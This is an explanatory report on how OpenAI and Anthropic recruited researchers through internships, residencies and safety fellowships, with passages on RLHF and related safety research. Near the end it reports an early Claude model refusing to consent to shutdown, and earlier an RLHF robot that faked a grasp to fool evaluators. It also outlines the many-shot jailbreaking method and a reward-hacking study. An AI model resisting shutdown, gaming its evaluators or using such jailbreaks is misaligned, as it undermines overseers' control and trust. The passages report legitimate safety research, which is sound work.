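| Rein Houthooft | Not given | Not given | Uncertainty in reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Prafulla Dhariwal | Undergraduate | MIT | Speech and vision | Yes |
| Catherine Olsson | Leaving a doctorate | New York University | Neuroscience, software | Yes |
| Linxi Fan | Finishing a bachelor's degree | Not given | Deep learning, including speech | No |
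| Jon Gauthier | Undergraduate | Not given | Training recursive neural networks | No |
| Harri Edwards | Doctoral student | Edinburgh | Models that adapt quickly | No |
| Taco Cohen | Doctoral student | Not given | Representation learning | No |
| Tambet Matiisen | Doctoral student | Tartu | Cooperating agents | No |

All three doctoral students from Berkeley and Stanford stayed, compared with four of the other nine interns. Chen may belong with the Berkeley group, since he had founded a startup with Duan, but OpenAI did not name his university.

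Berkeley students had unusually close ties to the lab. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who works on robot learning, had advised OpenAI since before its launch and took leave to work there full time, according to OpenAI's *Welcome Pieter and Shivon*. Jie Tang, an engineer who joined in the spring, had worked in Abbeel's lab. Either could have helped OpenAI judge Berkeley applicants, but OpenAI did not disclose who recommended the interns or approved their job offers.

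### How many stayed

In January 2017, OpenAI reported in another *Team update* that seven former interns had joined full time: Olsson, Ho, Christiano, Chen, Dhariwal, Houthooft and Duan. They made up 58% of the 12 interns, or 50% of 14 if Price and Mordatch are also counted.

Even the lower figure may be too high. OpenAI did not describe Christiano and Dhariwal as temporary when they arrived, and identified them as former interns only in the January announcement. An intern introduced the same way who then left would look like an ordinary employee and go uncounted. On a stricter count of only the 10 interns whom OpenAI described as temporary from the start, five stayed (50%). Adding Price and Mordatch lowers the rate to five of 12 (42%).

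OpenAI may also have had interns it never announced. If there were four and all of them left, the main estimate would fall to seven of 16, or 44%. But the count stops about five months after the August announcement, so it misses anyone hired after graduating.

OpenAI had 45 people in January 2017, and about 16% of them were former interns. It welcomed 15 other people in the same announcement, so the interns were seven of 22 newcomers, or 32%. On its tax return, OpenAI reported employing 52 people during 2016, but that total may include people who had left by January.

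OpenAI was small enough in 2016 that an intern could get to know much of the research staff in one summer, and it was hiring quickly. The conversion rate of that year's interns is therefore a poor guide to what a doctoral student could expect from a larger lab, or from OpenAI a few years later.

### Paul Christiano's internship

Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in Berkeley's theory group. He had won best paper and best student paper awards at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, for work on optimization and online learning. Brockman noted in his announcement that Christiano had also "written extensively" about AI safety.

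Christiano was interested in safety at least a year before his internship. In May 2015, the funder Open Philanthropy published notes on a conversation with him, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group*, as part of its investigation into risks from AI. He thought faster progress could leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that other effects might offset this, and he was very uncertain about the net effect. He favored bringing more talented researchers into the field.

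He also had a $50,000 grant to study how a system could act as its human operator would have wanted without constantly asking. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, explains that a person might need hours to evaluate a decision that a machine made in a second, so people can't check every decision. Christiano proposed asking them about the decisions where an answer would most reduce the system's uncertainty.

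He had joined OpenAI as an intern by the summer of 2016, according to a newsletter from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center where he was a research associate. That summer he also spoke at a safety workshop on how to specify preferences for AI systems. The *2016 summer program recap* (2016) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research nonprofit, identifies him as a Berkeley researcher.

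During the same period, Christiano moved closer to deep learning. In June, he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and four others. OpenAI announced Amodei's arrival in August. Christiano also lists a 2016 workshop paper with Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn on the connection between generative models and inferring a goal from someone's behavior. OpenAI could therefore watch a prize-winning theorist try more experimental research, though no public account describes his daily work or how the lab judged it.

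His thesis, *Manipulation-Resistant Online Learning*, is dated 2017. Since OpenAI had announced his full-time job by January of that year, he probably became an employee before he finished his doctorate.

### Teaching a machine by comparison

Five months after that announcement, OpenAI and DeepMind published the work for which Christiano is best known, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It addressed a basic problem in reinforcement learning. An agent learns by trying to earn a high reward, so someone has to write a formula for the reward. That is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task such as scrambling an egg, and an agent may satisfy a crude formula without doing what its designers wanted.

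The method replaces the formula with human judgments. The agent starts by acting at random. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices. The agent trains to earn a high predicted reward, and the person compares new clips of its improved behavior. The comparisons, the reward model's training and the agent's training all run at the same time.

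The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Chess ratings use a similar rule to predict who will win. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which prevents the model from becoming certain about any choice.

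To save human time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This resembles Christiano's earlier proposal to seek feedback where it would be most informative. Selecting clips this way was less successful than the basic method, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
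|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed; did well on Enduro but failed to pass the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned with under an hour of feedback |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

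People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The contractors who labeled most of the standard tasks took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of between 30 minutes and five hours. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The backflip best shows why the method was useful. Teaching an agent to do one took less than an hour of human time, during which the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, the resulting backflip was less elegant.

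The evidence was weaker than the headline results suggest. Each robotics result with human feedback came from a single run, while the comparison results were averages of five runs. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach, but the researchers stated in the paper that they had supplied the feedback for it themselves.

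The method also had weaknesses that matter for safety. When people gave feedback only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In another test, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera instead, because the reward model had learned what looked like a grasp to the evaluator. Adding lines to help people judge depth fixed that problem, but evaluators can't always tell when a behavior only looks correct.

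### From backflips to chatbots

The same procedure works for a language model, with people comparing two answers instead of two clips. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI used it to improve a model's summaries by having a few contractors compare them. The method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, as Anthropic did to train Claude. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) called it "the central method" for fine-tuning leading language models.

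Other researchers had trained agents on human comparisons before the 2017 paper, and Christiano and his co-authors described their main contribution as scaling the idea up to deep learning and much harder tasks. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has gone further than the paper supports, crediting Christiano with leading the invention of RLHF. One commenter on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought that if Christiano had not worked on RLHF, John Schulman's team at OpenAI would probably have tried it or something equally good.

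The paper's later importance is also weak evidence of what the internship itself achieved, because Christiano was an employee by the time the paper appeared and it is unclear whether he began the project as an intern. He stayed at OpenAI for several years after the internship and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). He left largely because he wanted to do more theoretical work on alignment, as he explained in an online question-and-answer session (AMA).

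### Whether anyone changed direction

Christiano was already interested in safety research when the internship gave him a job in it. The internship may have shifted his work from essays and theory toward experiments with neural networks, but that shift could also have come from working with Berkeley's deep learning researchers the same year.

Christiano may not have needed the internship to get the job. Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning doctorate at Stanford after two weeks, spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and joined its safety team in 2018 through an ordinary application. He described his preparation to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *PhD or programming*. Christiano had a much longer record in safety when he arrived in 2016, though OpenAI was then a new lab and may not have had a comparable position open.

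In its profiles of the other interns, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning, robotics, speech, vision and other machine learning topics, but no interest in safety. Ho's work on imitation learning was the closest to Christiano's, because both tried to teach a system what to do without a handwritten reward. The 2017 paper cites a method that Ho developed with Stefano Ermon as an example of the same trend. But imitation learning is useful for training robots regardless of any concern about safety, so the overlap is not evidence that Ho had moved into safety.

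Olsson seems the most likely to have changed direction. She had spent three years in a neuroscience doctorate at New York University and found the work solitary and slow. She asked Brockman whether OpenAI had any jobs, thinking she might otherwise have to do data science at a company she didn't care about. She moved into machine learning partly for prestige and pay. She told Wiblin and Harris that at OpenAI she concluded few people were thinking very seriously about AI's long-term effects, which "sort of inspired me to keep that on my radar."

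She then moved to Google Brain, where she worked on machine learning security in Ian Goodfellow's group and co-wrote a paper on adversarial examples with Christiano and others. By 2020, she was working on risks from advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, according to *Catherine Olsson '08* (Collins, 2020).

Her account is reasonable evidence that OpenAI influenced her, but it doesn't separate the internship from her later time on staff. Friends had already told her they were concerned about AI, and she had wanted to work somewhere that took AI's effects on humanity seriously. She might have reached the same field more slowly by another route.

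## OpenAI's Scholars, Residency and safety fellowships

By 2018 OpenAI offered summer internships for students, a Fellows program for people changing fields, and a Scholars program for people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. It merged the Fellows and Scholars programs into a salaried residency in 2022, and later offered money and mentors to safety researchers outside the company. The Fellows program and the residency were for people who came from other fields and were not in the middle of a degree, so not all of these routes were open to machine learning students at Berkeley and Stanford.

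### Fellows and Scholars, 2018 to 2021

Fellows spent six months at OpenAI learning to do AI research. For the first two months they worked through a curriculum, learned about the company's projects and wrote a research proposal. They spent the other four months carrying out the proposal with a mentor, on a team working on a topic such as robotics or generative models. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) offered up to six places, with pay similar to that of a selective software internship in the Bay Area. Applicants needed past projects or serious self-study, but no formal background in AI. Anyone in the middle of a degree had to apply for an internship instead.

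The first six Fellows finished in 2018, and at least two of them worked on projects that were not mainly about safety. Yilun Du trained energy-based models, which generate images by searching for ones they score as plausible. He found that they also performed well on data unlike their training data, which matters for robustness, though better image generation seems to have been the main aim. Sam McCandlish found a predictable trade-off between how much experience a system needs to reach a given score and how long it takes to train.

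OpenAI hired "a number" of the first six Fellows. In May 2019 it announced that it had hired all six members of the second class, whose backgrounds included classical music, statistics and mathematics (OpenAI, 2019). If "a number" means at least two but not all, between 8 and 11 of the 12 Fellows stayed, a conversion rate of 67% to 92%. The estimated rate for the 2016 interns was 42% to 58%. The comparison favors the Fellows program, because OpenAI gave priority to applicants who could join full time straight afterwards, and Fellows had no unfinished degree to go back to.

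The Scholars program required less experience and promised less. OpenAI (2018) invited people who could program in Python and follow introductory articles on calculus and linear algebra. Scholars studied deep learning full time, usually from home, and spent at least an hour a week on a video call with a mentor. They blogged weekly about what they were learning and had to publish the code for a final project. OpenAI hoped that some would join its staff, but its main aim was to make the whole field more diverse, so the program also succeeded when a Scholar took a job elsewhere.

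| Class | Length | Monthly stipend | Scholars | Examples of final projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Three months | $7,500 | 8 | Automatic music reviews |
| 2019 | Three months | $7,500 | 8 | Question answering with GPT-2; medical uses of reinforcement learning |
| 2020 | Four months | $8,500 | 7 | Predicting epileptic seizures; grammar in GPT-2 |
| 2021 | Six months | Not given | 9 | AI safety; scaling laws |

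Six of the eight Scholars in the first class were women, and none was a white man, according to Synced's *OpenAI Scholars Initiative Promotes Diversity in AI* (2018). OpenAI reported that all eight went on to work or teach in machine learning, and some joined the company. For the second class, OpenAI (2019) chose eight of 550 applicants (1.5%) and guaranteed each an interview for a full-time job. This made the program a more direct route into the lab, but OpenAI does not appear to have published how many Scholars passed the interview.

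Scholars' final projects regularly covered safety topics. In 2019, Janet Brown applied activation atlases, a way of mapping what an image network has learned, to image generators, according to OpenAI's list of that year's projects. In 2020, Jorge Orbay measured how interpretable models were after training on a video game called CoinRun, and Pamela Mishkin studied universal adversarial perturbations, single alterations that can fool a model on many different inputs, in language models. These were three of the 15 projects from the two years, or four if we include Alethea Power's study of how GPT-2 represents grammar, which is borderline interpretability. OpenAI (2021) listed AI safety and summarization from human feedback among the topics of the nine Scholars in the next class.

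Safety was a more common topic in Scholars' projects than in the publications of Google's early residents. However, the Scholars' projects were learning exercises lasting a few months, while many of the Google publications had passed conference review.

Kata Slama is the clearest link between the Scholars program and Berkeley. On *Katarina Slama*, the home page of her program blog, she explains that she had earned a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley, where she studied attention using recordings from inside people's skulls. Her 2020 Scholars project, on predicting epileptic seizures, was close to that work. According to Leike's list of publications, two years later she co-wrote *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* with Mishkin, Paul Christiano and others. That paper used RLHF to make a language model do what its users asked.

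Slama's career therefore shows a route from a Berkeley doctorate to alignment research at OpenAI, although she came from neuroscience rather than machine learning and entered the program after finishing her degree. Her project there was about seizures, so it doesn't suggest that the program itself drew her to alignment. Working among OpenAI's researchers afterwards is at least as likely to have done so.

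### From coursework to active projects

OpenAI announced the Residency as a new version of Fellows and Scholars, with less emphasis on a curriculum. The first residents started in April 2022 and joined OpenAI's teams for six months, working on existing projects for a full salary. One track led toward software engineering jobs and the other toward research. For the research track, OpenAI wanted people with a record of achievement in a field such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

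OpenAI also intended the Residency to lead to permanent jobs. In the previous three years, it had hired more than 20 full-time employees through its mentorship programs. They made up one in six of its technical staff, which implies a total of a little over 120. The one-in-six figure indicates how much OpenAI relied on these programs, but not what share of participants it hired. Outsiders can't calculate that share because OpenAI does not appear to have published the size of every Fellows class. Some people also went through both programs and could be counted twice.

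At least one of these hires, the former Scholar and Fellow Jonathan Ward, was due to return in 2022 to do safety research on the Alignment team. Ward credited a mentor, the computing tools and the community at OpenAI with developing a sense of which research questions were interesting. Ward did not say whether an interest in alignment came before the program or grew out of it.

Jackie Hehir, who managed the Residency, described its structure in an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later posted online. OpenAI matched each resident with a team and a mentor before the start date. The resident and mentor worked closely together for the first 60 to 90 days, while the resident completed an initial project. The resident then took on a larger project that mattered to the team, working independently, with the mentor as a coach. Residents presented their work halfway through and again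 at the end.

Hart Andrin, a mathematician who worked at hedge funds before becoming a resident in 2023, gave an example of a suitable project. A language model writes many step-by-step solutions to a math problem, and a second model learns to judge whether each step is correct. The researchers trust the solution that the second model rates highest. A person doing this work has to collect the data, train the second model, find out why the results differ from expectations and try again. Andrin had not worked on that project himself, but he considered it typical.

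The judge in his example closely resembles the reward model in Christiano's 2017 paper. A newcomer could therefore learn methods from alignment research without joining a safety team. OpenAI considered residents' interests when matching them with teams, and Hehir mentioned that safety excited some candidates. But a team also needed time to supervise a resident, so a candidate who wanted to work on safety could not count on joining a safety team.

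### Why machine learning students were a poor fit

OpenAI built the Residency to widen its hiring beyond people with standard training in machine learning. Its interviews tested mathematics and coding. Hehir said the standard was the same as for permanent staff, but the questions were different because the ordinary interviews would have favored people who already worked in AI. She had no fixed type of candidate in mind, and past hires included professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics.

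OpenAI was looking for residents from outside machine learning, and Hehir advised anyone whose main research aimed at advances in AI to apply for an ordinary job. Doctoral students in any subject could not stay enrolled during the residency, and people with academic posts had to take formal leave. New residents also had to start within about 60 to 100 days of the job posting, and Hehir told people still working on a degree to wait.

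A Stanford physicist who had just defended a thesis was therefore a better candidate for the Residency than a fourth-year Stanford doctoral student in computer science, even if the computer scientist knew far more about neural networks. If the Residency recruited from Berkeley and Stanford, it probably did so mostly from physics, mathematics and neuroscience departments, and mostly after graduation. Hehir suggested that the program could replace a doctorate in AI for some people.

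Akshay Jagadeesh earned a doctorate at Stanford, used computational models to study the brain, and held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard Medical School before joining OpenAI, where he works partly on safety, according to MATS's *Akshay Jagadeesh*. He does not describe himself there as a former resident, so his career shows only that OpenAI hired a neuroscientist with a Stanford doctorate for safety research.

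OpenAI required the first Scholars to study deep learning full time, opened the program to people at every level of experience, and told applicants they didn't need a doctorate. Hehir says the program looked for people pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees, but she joined the company around 2021, after most of the Scholars classes, so the documents from 2018 are better evidence of what the program was for.

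### Pay, intake and offers

Hehir expected OpenAI to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024, and probably no more than 30 to 40 in any year. OpenAI had between 10 and 20 residents at any time, which is consistent with hiring about 30 a year for six months each. Residents earned $210,000 a year, or $105,000 for the six-month program, and received the same benefits as other employees.

Hehir described the conversion rate as very high but below 100%. OpenAI was not aiming for 100%, because it took calculated risks on unusual candidates. Every resident offered a permanent job had accepted, so the offer rate and the conversion rate were the same. Hehir did not give the number or explain who made the final decision. She said that residents on the same team were not competing for a single job.

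In the Fortune article *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, Lazarus (2025) put the intake at around 30 a year and wrote that nearly every resident who performed well got an offer. The share of all residents who got offers therefore depends on how many performed well. Lazarus drew on the same information session as Hehir, so the article does not independently confirm Hehir's figures. Lazarus also noted that the program made financial sense because a resident's salary was small next to the pay packages that rivals such as Meta were offering established researchers.

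The hiring rate was probably high partly because of how OpenAI designed the residency. OpenAI put residents through several technical interviews, chose people who were free to stay, and placed them on teams with room for someone new. Some residents might have got jobs there without the program, though career changers were less likely than doctoral students in machine learning to pass interviews written for specialists in the field.

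### A weaker promise in 2026

OpenAI changed its public description of the Residency between the 2025 and 2026 intakes. Applications for *Residency 2025* closed in October 2024, and OpenAI planned to begin interviews for *Residency 2026* as early as January 2026.

| | 2025 posting | 2026 posting |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A pathway into AI for people from other fields | A "talent discovery engine" for possible future leaders in AI research |
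| Preferred background | Research outside deep learning, or exceptional software engineering | A wider range, including startup founders, self-taught engineers and researchers from nearby fields |
| By the end | Residents become full-time contributors | Some residents may be considered for permanent jobs |
| Commitment required | Available to join full time afterwards | Open to being considered for a full-time job |
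| Pay | Not listed | $18,300 a month, plus equity |

The monthly salary comes to $219,600 a year, about 5% more than Hehir's figure. The prospects after six months look less certain, because in 2026 OpenAI made permanent jobs depend on "business needs" as well as performance. A resident could do well and still have to leave because no team had a vacancy.

OpenAI may have become more selective, or it may only have worded its advertisement more carefully. Hehir had already acknowledged in 2024 that some residents did not stay, so the new wording is compatible with the old practice. OpenAI does not appear to have published a conversion rate for either intake that would show which is true.

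The 2026 posting also dropped the emphasis on fields outside deep learning. A new machine learning PhD could now take it as encouragement to apply, although applying for a regular job would still lead to a permanent position without a six-month trial. Apart from a standard paragraph about the company's mission, neither posting mentions safety research.

### Internships for enrolled students

OpenAI's internship was its program for people still at university. For the summer of 2019, OpenAI advertised three-month placements, starting in May, for students in the last year of a bachelor's degree or doctorate. Interns could contribute to large projects, such as OpenAI's robotics work, and do their own research. OpenAI wanted applicants with a strong research record, especially first-author papers, as well as good engineering skills and open-source contributions.

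Applicants had to be available for work within a year of finishing the internship, which suggests OpenAI was looking for future employees, much as Google does with summer interns in their next-to-last year. Students who applied by early November 2018 could have an answer by December 21. Others could apply until March, or until mid-February if they needed permission to work in the United States.

The preference for final-year students could cause trouble for international students at Stanford, because the computer science department limits CPT late in the doctorate. If those limits applied in 2019, a student might have had to choose between applying a year early, when OpenAI was less interested, and applying when the department would no longer authorize the work.

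OpenAI did not mention safety as a topic for its 2019 interns, and the only host team it named was robotics, as an example. An intern could still have worked on its safety team, which was active at the time. It is unclear how many research interns OpenAI took between 2020 and 2026, which teams they joined, and how many came from Berkeley or Stanford.

Two Berkeley doctoral students joined OpenAI's safety teams in these years, but neither has a documented internship there. Sam Toyer was a doctoral student in EECS from 2018 to 2024, advised by Stuart Russell, and then joined OpenAI's model safety team, according to *Sam Toyer*, a profile by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Micah Carroll works on OpenAI's safety team while on leave from a Berkeley doctorate about AI alignment, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*. His thesis research covered systems that influence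 or manipulate their users, and at OpenAI he is interested in deception and how well people can monitor AI.

Either may have been an intern, but OpenAI could also have judged both on their research at Berkeley. Their careers are better evidence of a direct route from a Berkeley safety group to an OpenAI safety team than of a route through any program. Carroll's career also shows that a student could join OpenAI before finishing the doctorate.

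### The Superalignment grants

In December 2023 OpenAI began offering funding to outside safety researchers. Its Superalignment team was looking for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may not work on such systems because people cannot reliably judge, for example, whether a million lines of complicated code written by a model are safe to run. Northwestern University's notice to its researchers about the funding, titled *OpenAI*, used that example and gave a deadline of February 18, 2024.

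OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a $10 million program in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. University labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs.

The fellowship suited doctoral students far better than the Residency did. They could stay at Berkeley or Stanford, keep their advisor and get enough money for computing to run experiments that the advisor might not have been able to fund. OpenAI asked grant recipients for a brief quarterly email and for public results at the end. Unlike an intern, a fellow could therefore expect to use the work in a thesis.

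For the same reasons, the fellowship was a poor trial for a job. OpenAI would have seen the quarterly emails and the finished research, but not the student's daily work. The money could draw a student toward alignment, but applicants had to submit a concrete research plan and explain why it mattered, which favored students who already knew the field.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients, so the number of fellows at Berkeley and Stanford is unknown. The full $10 million budget could have paid for at most 66 student fellowships, and any of the larger grants OpenAI awarded must have taken a good part of that money.

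OpenAI later dissolved the Superalignment team. It is unclear whether this affected students who already had fellowships, or who at OpenAI then read their reports. Students who had already been paid could have continued at their universities, because their research did not require an office or a supervisor at OpenAI. The larger loss may have been a chance of a job, since the team most interested in their work no longer existed.

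### A safety fellowship in Berkeley

OpenAI's next offer to outside researchers, the Safety Fellowship, included mentors as well as money. OpenAI (2026) announced it on April 6, 2026, as a pilot running from September 14 to February 5, 2027. Fellows would work with OpenAI mentors on subjects such as safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. By the end they had to produce substantial work, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They could work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a nonprofit that houses AI safety researchers. Constellation also handled applicants' questions.

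OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI readiness teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Even if OpenAI wanted better publicity, the New Yorker article can at most have influenced the day of the announcement, because a program with mentors, desks and an application form takes longer than a few hours to arrange.

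Fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). The stipend comes to about $81,000 over 21 weeks, or roughly $200,000 at an annual rate. OpenAI was willing to pay these outside safety researchers only about 9% less than the 2026 salary of residents, whom it was training for its own staff, though fellows receive no equity.

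Selection resembled the early stages of hiring. Applicants described their careers and ambitions and named people who could recommend them. Those who passed the first stage took technical tests and interviewed with mentors. OpenAI valued research ability and judgment more than particular degrees and welcomed people from social science and cybersecurity as well as computer science.

OpenAI accepted foreign students working under CPT, so the fellowship must have been open to some people partway through a degree. But it required full-time availability and its dates covered most of the fall term, which made it hard to do while meeting Berkeley's enrollment rules. International students at Berkeley also risked losing their place shortly before the start, because the university suspended new CPT authorizations.

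Fellows can use OpenAI's models through its public interface, with free credits, but have no access to its internal systems. They can test how a released model behaves but probably can't study an unreleased one or examine how OpenAI trained it. The mentor has about five months to watch a fellow choose problems and interpret results, which is longer than most internships, but learns less about how the fellow would handle OpenAI's code or work with its staff on a project.

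The research may also have little effect on OpenAI's products. Waters (2026) notes in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* that outside fellows usually have no direct authority over releases, and that OpenAI did not explain how it would use their findings. OpenAI also did not promise fellows an interview, although it had promised one to the 2019 Scholars. But it listed developing "the next generation of talent" among the program's purposes, so it may still recruit fellows.

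Some of OpenAI's safety researchers also supervise outsiders through MATS, as members of DeepMind's safety team do. The mentors listed in MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* work on subjects including interpretability, monitoring and training methods, and the placements are in the San Francisco Bay Area. A Berkeley or Stanford student who wants to work with OpenAI's safety staff can therefore apply through two outside programs, neither of which makes the student an employee.

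OpenAI was due to notify successful Safety Fellowship applicants by July 25, 2026. It does not appear to have announced the first cohort, so the number of fellows and their universities are unknown.

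## Anthropic's first residency and student collaborations

Before 2025, Anthropic tried out researchers through a residency and through joint projects with students and others outside the company. It does not appear to have published intake or hiring figures for either. The evidence is a job posting, Anthropic's own list of joint papers, and what a few participants and mentors have said about their work.

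### The "Resident" posting

In a posting titled *Resident*, which covered San Francisco, New York and London, Anthropic offered residencies of 6 to 12 months for people in other fields who wanted to move into machine learning. Applicants needed Python, linear algebra and calculus, enough deep learning to implement the basic ideas, and significant experience in research or software engineering. The strongest candidates would also be experts in another technical subject.

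Anthropic also wanted people who cared about making AI safe, so residents were likely to arrive with some interest in safety. If any later worked on AI safety, that is weak evidence that the residency steered them there. OpenAI's two recent Residency postings have no such criterion.

Anthropic asked strong candidates to be open to a permanent job if the residency suggested a good fit, but did not explain who would decide. An undated posting for its Societal Impacts team, still on a job board in January 2026, was more definite. Anthropic was open to a six-month residency for that job and expected residents who did well to become permanent staff.

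Anthropic's general posting did not exclude enrolled students, but the work was full time, so a Berkeley student could hardly have done it while meeting the university's enrollment rules.

Residents would join a company that worked as one team on a few large projects. Anthropic told applicants that a well-documented negative result was almost as valuable as a discovery. If mentors applied that standard, residents could make a good impression even if their projects failed, so they had less reason to choose safe, showy work.

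The residency's pay is unclear. Anthropic promised salary, equity and benefits, but in what looks like standard text for all its jobs. The salary range is blank in a July 2024 copy of the *Resident* listing on an investor's job board. According to the same standard text, pay depended partly on performance in interviews "or in a work trial," so Anthropic was probably giving some ordinary candidates a trial too.

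### When it ran and who stayed

A list of AI residencies kept by dangkhoasdc and other volunteers includes Anthropic's under 2022, so the program was open by then. The list has no entry for it under 2023 or 2024, yet the posting was still online in April and July 2024. Anthropic may have taken applications throughout, or it may have left an old advertisement up. The same list is the evidence that Google's residency ended in 2020. The missing Anthropic entries weaken that evidence slightly, although volunteers were less likely to miss a program with a yearly deadline.

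The number of residents is unknown. At least two people have held the title, and neither stayed at Anthropic.

Kamilė Lukošiūtė matched the posting well. She had a master's degree in physics from the University of Amsterdam and was a resident in alignment research, according to GovAI's *Kamile Lukosiute*. In 2023 she co-wrote an Anthropic paper on tracing a model's answers to its training data. After leaving Anthropic, she did AI security research at Cisco and then joined GovAI, an AI governance nonprofit, where she studies how attackers could misuse advanced AI. She calls herself a researcher in AI safety, security and evaluations.

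Nathan Hu earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Stanford and, before starting his doctorate there, spent part of a gap year at Anthropic studying reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) with Evan Hubinger. Hu was the first author of the resulting report, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Later in the gap year he worked on another project through MATS, and then he began his doctorate on the interpretability of language models. The *Lab Members* page of IRIS Lab, the Stanford group where he worked as an undergraduate, gives the same order of events.

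Like Melody Guan and Kelvin Xu at Google, Hu did his residency before his doctorate. Unlike the newcomers Anthropic advertised for, he already had a record in machine learning, including joint first authorship of a 2023 paper on adapting language models. That record would also have helped him in an ordinary job application.

These two careers can't show how many residents Anthropic hired. A resident who took a permanent job might list only "Anthropic" on a public profile, so residents who left are easier to find.

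### Projects with outside researchers

When it announced its Fellows Program in December 2024, Anthropic said it had completed "about a dozen" projects with outside collaborators in the past year, many of which had led to papers at leading conferences. Anthropic marked 12 papers as products of collaborations between its mentors and outside safety researchers, but did not say which were from that year.

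The 12 papers cover topics such as debates between language models, explanations that misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and whether models can report on their own states. Three are about jailbreaks and other ways of making a model misbehave, or defenses against them. Safety is far more prominent in these papers than in the publications of Google's 2016 residents, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate a safety program.

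One of the 12, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), has a Stanford doctoral student among its authors. The researchers filled a prompt with examples of an assistant behaving badly to get the model to do the same. The attack became more effective as they added examples, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. Such long prompts had only recently become possible, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had increased how much text their models could take in at once.

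The Stanford student was Rylan Schaeffer. His research group, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, lists Google, Meta and Google DeepMind among the places where he has worked or interned, but not Anthropic, so he probably contributed as an outside collaborator. It is unclear how he met his Anthropic co-authors or who paid for his time. The paper has 34 authors, so being listed as one shows very little about what he did.

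Nina Panickssery, another author, had been a software engineer at Stripe. She took part in MATS in summer 2023 and then joined Anthropic, where she works on pre-training data, according to MATS's page *Nina Panickssery*. Dan Valentine took part in MATS the same summer and also joined Anthropic, according to MATS's page *Dan Valentine*.

### Two doctoral students from Toronto

Cem Anil, the first author of *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, worked at Anthropic while he was a doctoral student at the University of Toronto. His advisor, Roger Grosse, was a visiting researcher at Anthropic. In the talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023), he described a project with Anil and another of his students, Juhan Bae, who was also working at Anthropic. Anil and Bae probably came to Anthropic through Grosse. He did not give their job titles or say who paid them, so they may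 have been interns, contractors or visitors.

They wanted to know which training documents lead a model to give a particular answer. The obvious test is to add a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but that costs far too much for a large model. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimize the model's loss, a measure of its errors. Researchers then imagine adding a document z with a tiny weight ε. As that weight rises from zero, the best parameters change at the rate:

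dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) describes how the loss on the new document changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves around its minimum. Once researchers know how the parameters would move, they can estimate how much more or less likely the answer would become.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it directly for a model with billions of them. Grosse's team used an approximation from optimization research, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models studied earlier had hundreds of millions. The team still had to search about 10 million passages of training text to find the most influential ones.

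One test case was an early version of Claude that refused to consent to being shut down. The passages that most influenced this response included science fiction in which the computer HAL expresses loneliness, and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. Larger models drew on more relevant text. For an arithmetic problem about selling clips, the most influential passage for a model with 800 million parameters only repeated the word "clips," while the one for the largest model contained similar reasoning.

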